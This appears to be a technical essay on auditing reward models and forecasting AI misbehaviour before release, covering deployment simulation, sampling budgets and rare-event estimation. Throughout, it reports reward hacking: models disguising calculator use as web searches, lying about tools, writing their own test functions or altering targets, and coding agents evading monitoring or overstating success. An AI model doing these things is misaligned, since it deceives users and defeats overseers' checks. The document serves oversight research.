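The simulation did worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but it predicted the rate of lying about tools far better than the simple forecast, which assumes that the previous model's rate won't change. It came closer than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A forecast of no change is hard to beat where rates change little. Because the developer can't know in advance which categories will change a lot, the simulation's better record on those is less useful than it looks.

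### A 21-fold miss

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. An automated search of simulated responses would have found this behavior before GPT-5.1's release, according to a retrospective test. However, its actual rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times the forecast and more than three times the previous model's rate.

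Williams, Sheahan and colleagues traced the errors by also having GPT-5.4 regenerate its responses to its own users' messages. If that rerun produces a behaviour at some rate, the error splits into two factors:

real rate / forecast = (real rate / rerun rate) × (rerun rate / forecast)

The first factor compares real and simulated responses from the same period, so it reflects differences between the simulation and the live product. The second compares new conversations with old ones. If the simulation had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that most of the remaining error arose because the simulation generated responses with different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

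Old conversations were therefore a reasonably good sample of new use, at least between similar models released a few months apart. The conditions under which the model answered mattered more. An auditor could carefully refine the share of each kind of prompt and still get the wrong rate because a search tool behaves differently in the test.

Tools are a particular problem for agents, because files and websites change and an unreleased model could damage live systems. For internal coding tasks, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' replies. When this model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only connections, a judge picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. OpenAI has kept using the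 method for agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found about half as many signs of more severe misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sample size also limits which failures a simulation can catch. The researchers warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the practical limit of the company's experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If 500 million users each had one conversation in a week, a one-in-ten-million failure would happen about 50 times.

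Finding nothing new is also weaker evidence than it sounds. For GPT-5.4, the researchers concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses. That conclusion assumes their automated search would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The one known success, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was fairly common, so it is little evidence that the search would notice rare behaviours.

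### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute for the logs by having recent OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations.

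In the main paper's comparison across three models, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. WildChat forecasts also identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat prompts reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though they were two or three years old. But individual forecasts could be much further off. In Sheahan and Carroll's own analysis, the range containing 95% of the forecasts extended to errors of about 11-fold.

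The errors were largest for behaviours tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Newer public data may fill part of this gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some of them from a public dataset called SWE-chat. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each appeared in around 2% of sessions.

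An auditor of an openly available reward model could use the prompts in WildChat or SWE-chat in the same way, as long as the current policy writes new answers to them.

### From testing policies to testing rewards

A policy test captures the combined effect of all the rewards, the training data and the system's instructions, which an audit of a single reward model can't do. But it needs a trained policy, and it can't show which reward caused a fault. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI could only list changes that may have contributed, but in the goblin case it found the responsible reward by comparing scores.

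Developers could combine the two approaches before training. The current policy would write several responses to each conversation in a sample of recent use. The reward model would score them, and a separate judge would mark any that showed a tracked behaviour, such as lying about tools or flattering the user. The average difference in score between marked and unmarked responses to the same conversation would show which behaviours the reward model favours. The developer could then record a forecast, such as "lying about tools will become more common", train the policy and check whether it was right. OpenAI does not report having tried this.

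Several features of Deployment Simulation would carry over to reward model audits. Committing to forecasts in advance would stop the auditor from explaining away a bad result, and the previous policy's rates would provide a simple baseline to beat. Using real conversations would also reduce the risk that the policy recognises a test and behaves differently. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the samples from each traditional evaluation.

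The scoring would need realistic conditions too. A reward model that receives tool results during training has to receive them in the audit. If it receives only the final reply, it can't distinguish a real search from a calculation that the policy presents as a search, however well it ranks the replies.

Rare behaviours would still be hard to audit. Under the tilting formula, with β at 0.5, a score advantage of 0.5 × log 3 ≈ 0.55 points is enough to triple the frequency of a rare behaviour. Before GPT-5.4, calculator hacking appeared in about 11 of every 100,000 responses, so an auditor who sampled 100,000 responses at random would have only about 11 examples from which to estimate an advantage of that size.

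## How should a limited audit budget be divided?

Suppose an auditor can pay for 1,000 reference judgements. Random samples of real use are better for measuring the error rate, while cases picked because they look suspicious are better for finding rare answers that training might exploit. An auditor who wants to do both has to decide how to divide the judgements between them.

### Two budgets

The simplest arrangement is to keep the two purposes apart. When OpenAI tests new chatbots, it uses Deployment Simulation to estimate how often fairly common misbehaviour will occur, and targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) to look for rare, severe failures. In software engineering, *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) proposed a method meant to overcome the limits of operational testing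 in systems that need high reliability. It reported better reliability in an evaluation using probability theory and simulation, but a simulation can't show how well real testers guess where the faults are.

It makes sense to set the estimation budget first, because the required precision determines its size. In the earlier example with three kinds of prompt, reward model A's usage-weighted error was 6.8% and the developer's limit was 8%. If the estimate stays at 6.8% and the auditor splits labels in proportion to use, about 1,125 labels would bring the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound down to 8%. An auditor with 2,000 labels could use the other 875 to look for errors. The search should be done before the estimate, because each repair changes the reward model.

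The search budget goes further if auditors turn each defect they find into a test that takes little effort to run. *TestJack* (2026) does this for coding benchmarks. An AI agent audits randomly chosen attempts at a task, then runs any failing test it finds on all the other attempts. When many attempts share a defect, the number of agent audits approaches the number of distinct defects instead of the number of faulty attempts. The method can still miss a defect that occurs only in attempts the agent never audited. Similarly, a reward model auditor who found that a compliment raised the score of one bad answer could add the same compliment to thousands of answers and score them again, without collecting new reference judgements.

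Separate budgets also let the auditor follow hunches. But examples chosen on a hunch have no known sampling probability, so the auditor can't use their labels to estimate the error rate.

### One sample for both purposes

If the auditor does know the sampling probabilities, suspicious cases can count towards the estimate. Let D(z) be the probability of case z in real use, S(z) its probability in the auditor's sample, and ℓ(z) the size of the reward model's error on it. The importance-weighting estimator from n sampled cases is

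estimated error = (1/n) · Σ [D(zᵢ) / S(zᵢ)] · ℓ(zᵢ)

A case that the auditor samples ten times as often as it occurs in use gets a weight of one tenth. The estimator is right on average because each case is sampled with probability S(z), which cancels the S(z) in the denominator. This works only if S(z) is above zero for every case that could occur in use and contain an error.

Being right on average doesn't make an estimate precise. If L is the true error, the variance is

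(1/n) · [Σ D(z)² · ℓ(z)² / S(z) − L²]

The fraction becomes very large for a case that is common in use but rare in the sample. Suppose a classifier that needs little compute can recognise flattering answers, which make up 1% of the policy's output. The reward model overscores half of these and 2% of the others, so the true error rate is 2.48%. The table shows the effect of drawing more flattering answers into a sample of 1,000.

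| Flattering share of the sample | Flattering answers labelled | Weight of each other answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in use | 10 | 1 | 0.49 points |
| 50% | 500 | 1.98 | 0.62 points |
| 90% | 900 | 9.9 | 1.4 points |
| 99% | 990 | 99 | 4.4 points |

The even split loses little precision and provides fifty times as many flattering answers to study. The estimate in the last row is useless because the sample contains only about ten other answers. 82% of the time, the reward model overscores none of them and the estimate is about 0.5%. If it overscores even one, that answer adds 9.9 points and pushes the estimate above 10%. The auditor therefore almost never reports a figure near the truth.

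For estimation alone, the most precise sample would contain about 5% flattering answers. Someone collecting examples for retraining would want far more.

The auditor can limit the weights by drawing a share α of the cases from real use and the rest from the fault-seeking distribution F, so that S = αD + (1 − α)F. No weight can then exceed 1/α. With α at one half, the largest possible weight is 2, and the standard error is at most about 41% larger than with ordinary sampling when errors are rare. In the example, two separate budgets of 500 would give a standard error of 0.70 points from the random half alone. Combining the samples would reduce it to 0.62, a modest gain that requires keeping track of every sampling probability.

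In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance weighting to measure how often language models give harmful answers to a particular prompt. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the unsafe one. To keep the two versions close, they either mixed the models' probabilities at each token or let the original model take over after the first few tokens.

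Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also showed that testing one answer per prompt can miss a lot of harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most probable words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times with random sampling.

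An auditor could sample from a steered policy in the same way and count the answers that the reward model overscores. This requires access to the policy's activations and the probability of every token. Mixing policies at each token limits the weights much less than mixing whole answers. With equal shares and 100 tokens, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ for mixing at each token and 2 for mixing whole answers.

### A minimum for every stratum

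Many auditors know only which stratum a prompt belongs to, but they can still choose how many labels each stratum gets. Neyman allocation, the most precise split for estimating the overall figure, gives each stratum labels in proportion to its share of use times the standard deviation of its errors. For model A, that means 584 labels for everyday advice, 319 for coding and 97 for medical questions. The standard error is 0.74 points, only slightly lower than the 0.77 from a proportional split. To use this method, the auditor would also have to know the error rates in advance or estimate them from a pilot.

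An equal split can be much less accurate than a proportional one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 2.46 percentage points under a proportional split, 2.41 under Neyman allocation and 4.56 under an equal split. The equal split would need about 3.4 times as many labels to match the proportional one. Most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so the equal split wasted labels on groups that hardly affected the total.

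A minimum avoids most of this loss of precision. Suppose the auditor reserves 200 of the 1,000 labels for medical questions and splits the rest in proportion to use, about 590 for everyday advice and 210 for coding. The standard error of model A's overall figure rises only from 0.77 to 0.78 points. The 95% range for its medical error rate narrows from 17% to 43% under a fully proportional split to between 24% and 36%, which is enough to show that the rate exceeds a 20% limit.

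The minimum uses few labels here because there is only one small stratum. With 30 strata, a minimum of 200 labels each would take 6,000 in total, so the auditor would have to apply the minimum only to strata where a separate verdict matters.

A stratum with no labels needs a cautious assumption about its error rate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divided a square of possible inputs into 62,500 cells and weighted each cell's error rate by its probability in use. If a cell contained examples with different correct labels, they counted every input in it as an error. If model A's medical stratum had no labels, counting every input in it as an error would put the model's overall error at up to 5.3 + 5 = 10.3%, above the 8% limit.

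Using a language model as the judge may save less than it seems to, because people still have to label examples to measure the judge's mistakes. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a model with a judge on the same exam questions. Only six needed fewer human labels than checking the model's answers directly, even assuming unlimited free verdicts from the judge. One judge was right 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many human labels as direct checking, because it accepted too many wrong answers and correcting for that increased the uncertainty.

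### Counting harm as well as frequency

So far, a wrong ranking of two dinner recipes has counted as much as a wrong ranking of two drug doses. A severity weight changes that. If stratum k has a share wₖ of use, an error rate eₖ and a severity sₖ, the weighted loss is

loss = Σ wₖ · sₖ · eₖ

Suppose a medical error counts ten times as much as any other. Model A's loss is then 2.8 + 2.5 + 15 = 20.3 points, and model B's is 8.4 + 2 + 3 = 13.4. Model A did better under usage weights, but adding severity puts model B ahead, as equal weights did. Because medical errors now count ten times, a loss of 20.3 points does not mean that 20.3% of rankings are wrong.

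Severity also changes which split of the labels is best. The table gives the standard error of each figure for model A.

| Labels for everyday advice, coding, medical | Usage-weighted error | Loss with medical errors counted tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 700, 250, 50 (proportional) | 0.77 points | 3.3 points |
| 590, 210, 200 (with a medical minimum) | 0.78 points | 1.8 points |
| 333 each | 0.87 points | 1.5 points |
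| 311, 170, 519 (best for the tenfold loss) | 0.97 points | 1.4 points |

The equal split does nearly as well here as the best split. That is a better reason to use it than fairness between categories, but this result depends on the rare stratum also being the dangerous one.

The factor of ten is invented, and it determines which model wins. The two models tie when a medical error counts 4.25 times as much as any other, so the people choosing between them only need to agree on whether a medical error is worse than about four other errors. The developer has an interest in a weight that lets its product pass, and if it sets the weight after seeing the results, it can choose which model wins. Doctors can better judge the harm of bad medical advice, and a hospital that buys the chatbot may reasonably want a higher weight than the developer does. Whoever sets the weight should do so before the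 audit, and the report should give the break-even value so that readers who prefer a different weight can see whether it would change the result.

Topic is also a crude measure of severity. Many errors on medical questions are harmless, such as preferring the clumsier of two safe answers. In Zhao and colleagues' example of traffic lights, mistaking red for green is a safety problem, while the opposite mistake only affects performance. An audit would measure severity more accurately if the person judging each pair of answers also graded the harm.

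Auditors who prefer not to trade one kind of harm against another can analyse each level of severity separately, as Frankl and colleagues suggest. A developer could require a medical error rate below 20% and reject model A however well it handles recipes. Setting the limit is still a value judgement, but nobody has to decide how many recipe errors equal one medical error.

### Small groups of users

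One objection to usage weighting is that it gives more weight to people who type more. Suppose a group accounts for 1% of use, and the reward model is wrong on 40% of its prompts. A retrained version lowers the error rate on everyday advice from 4% to 3%, which reduces the overall error rate by 0.7 points. It also raises the small group's error rate to 90%, but this adds only 0.5 points to the overall rate, so a usage-weighted audit would record a net improvement of 0.2 points.

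Equal coverage does not reliably answer this objection, because it protects only categories that someone has defined. Benchmarks usually define them by topic, but people who write in a minority language ask about every topic. Their prompts would be a small part of each category, so an equal-coverage average could hide them too. Setting a minimum number of labels for the group itself would avoid this, provided the auditor can identify its prompts without intruding on privacy.

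The auditor can also give each user, rather than each message, equal weight. Sampling directly from a message log gives someone who sends 100 messages a day a hundred times the weight of someone who sends one. Sampling users first and then one message from each removes this difference, though a group's share of the sample still depends on how many members it has.

Reporting the worst group's result beside the average is a further safeguard, but in small samples a group can look bad by chance. If a reward model has a 10% error rate for each of 20 groups, and each group gets 50 labels, there is a 70% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 18% or more. An auditor should therefore label a new sample from any group that looks bad before concluding that the reward model treats it worse.

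### Looking for errors that someone would meet

Usage can also guide the search for errors. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. Search methods can produce huge numbers of these, many of which nobody would ever encounter. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) wanted to concentrate on those likely to occur in use, which they called operational adversarial examples. They compared the rest to Adams's 5,000-year faults.

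They proposed a loop of five steps:

1. Estimate the operational profile.
2. Choose starting inputs that are both common in use and likely to be near an error.
3. Search around each one for realistic variations that fail.
4. Retrain the network on the failures.
5. Measure its reliability in use, and use the result to adjust the next search.

The last step addresses a common weakness of fault-seeking by checking whether the repairs helped users. But the proposal was a research plan without experiments. It also excluded malicious attackers because their behaviour is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

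That exclusion matters for reward models because a policy in training, like an attacker, produces more of whatever succeeds. To be useful here, "operational" would have to describe prompts that are common in use and answers that are likely after optimization. The tilting formula gives a rough forecast of those answers.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that a search can find a bad answer without showing how likely that answer is. Several recent methods are designed to estimate this probability.

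Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability p that a given prompt produces the behaviour in question. Most prompts have a tiny p, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. The researchers take the ten highest values in a small test set and convert each to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, the highest scores often rise linearly with log n, where n is the number of prompts. The researchers fit that line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

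Suppose the most dangerous prompt in a hundred produces the behaviour once in a million answers, and the most dangerous in a thousand produces it once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of this probability has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by a third, the most dangerous prompt in 100,000 will produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A test of a thousand prompts with one answer each would probably have found nothing.

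In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. A simpler method that extrapolated from the whole test set underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for these forecasts. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to judge whether to expect a problem within a week or within a decade.

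Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and prompts in use come from the same distribution and that the model stays the same, so their method suits a finished product better than a policy in training. It also needs very small probabilities as inputs, which they mostly calculated for a specified phrase or keyword. Angell and colleagues' estimates, which also gave accurate forecasts for new prompts, could replace these.

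In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in stages. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, generate similar ones, and repeat the process with a higher threshold. To estimate how likely a failure is, they multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share of the last set that meets the target. If three stages each keep 10%, and 40% of the last set meets the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4 = 0.0004. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers.

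But Eshra and colleagues draw their prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary space, so the probabilities do not describe real use, as they warn. The method could help an auditor compare two reward models on the same artificial prompts, but a developer couldn't use it to estimate how many customers would see an error.

### Spending labels while the policy trains

An auditor can also use labels during training to correct the rewards as mistakes appear. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how to do this on a fixed budget. They trained policies with a program check that hacks could pass, and used a stronger check to identify which passing answers were hacks.

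The experiments used two environments. In LeetCode, a model with 4 billion parameters solved programming problems and could cheat by writing its own test function for the grader to run. In Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model combined given numbers to reach a target and could cheat by changing the target. About a quarter of the answers were already hacks when the experiments began, and training continued for 40 steps.

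The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. An answer that passes when the others fail gets a strong push. In a group of K answers, k of which pass, the push on each passing answer is

√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k)]

| Passing answers out of 16 | Push on each passing answer |
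|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

A hack that is the only passing answer in its group is reinforced nearly seven times as strongly as one among 12 passing answers. Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest passing answers first, checking every passing answer in a group before moving to the next, until they had checked about a third of all passing answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code.

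They also changed the penalty for a caught hack. If a caught hack earns the same reward as an ordinary failure, and every passing answer in a group is a caught hack, all the answers get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. So they set the reward for a caught hack as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In LeetCode a pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so a caught hack earned −2.5. In a group where every pass is a caught hack, this pushes the policy away from hacking as strongly as the unpenalized reward would have pushed it toward hacking.

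| LeetCode | Hacks in the last ten steps | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest passing answers first | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| No audit | 53% | 0 |

The first two rows cover three runs each, with the same penalty and the same budget rule. Starting with low-pass groups used about half as many labels, because the budget was a share of passing answers and the number of passing answers fell as the hacks disappeared. The audit order wasn't enough on its own. With the ordinary failure reward for caught hacks, auditing the lowest-pass groups left 46% hacks, no better than the 42% from auditing random groups. A budget of 10% of passes was too small and left 40% to 45% hacks.

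### Why measuring and correcting need different labels

The labels that stopped the hacking would have overstated how common it was. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the passing answers checked in low-pass groups were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly ordered groups. An auditor who reported the low-pass figures as the hack rate among all passing answers would have put that rate roughly a quarter too high.

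Li and colleagues contrast their rule, which worked in training, with the opposite rule from a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026). Sakib and colleagues directed audits towards groups with more passing answers to reduce the variance of their estimates of the training signal. They used a fixed set of coding attempts and did not train a policy.

An invented example shows why both can be right. Suppose a batch contains seven groups of 16 answers. Twelve answers pass in the first group, and two pass in each of the other six. In each group, the passing answers are either all hacks or all genuine, with even odds. Twelve labels are enough to check every passing answer in the first group or every passing answer in the other six.

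| Twelve labels spent on | Variance removed from the count of hacks | Total push on the labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| The group with 12 passes | 36 | 6.7 |
| The six groups with two passes | 6 | 30.7 |

The large group could contain either no hacks or 12, so checking it removes most of the doubt about the total number of hacks. But each hack there has little influence on the policy. The small groups contribute less to the doubt about the total but have over four times as much influence on training.

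Importance weighting can correct training without bias whichever answers the auditor checks. Li and colleagues tried this in Countdown-Code. If the auditor checks a passing answer with probability 0.28, dividing the correction by 0.28 makes up on average for the hacks that escape, so a caught hack receives −5.94 instead of −0.8. This nearly eliminated hacking, but in three runs the policies solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with the low-pass rule. A version that corrected whole groups, which Li and colleagues took from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, did 8.0 to 11.5 points worse than the low-pass rule.

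Auditing every passing answer gave results within about two points of the low-pass rule, so bias was not the problem. The unbiased methods make the same correction as a full audit on average, but they make it in occasional large steps. For a group checked with probability q, the variance of the correction is (1 − q)/q times the square of the full correction. That factor is 2.6 when q is 0.28, and 99 when q is 0.01. In one run, checking low-pass groups more often while keeping the correction unbiased recovered most of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues did not establish which part of the randomness lowered accuracy.

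In these experiments, Li and colleagues audited program checks, not learned reward models. A reward model gives graded scores, so there are no passing answers to count. The nearest equivalent would be to label the answers that score furthest above the others for the same prompt, since training reinforces those most strongly, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Their stronger check was also cheap, and they assumed it was reliable. For most reward models the stronger check is a person, and if that person favors flattering answers, the corrections will train the policy to flatter.
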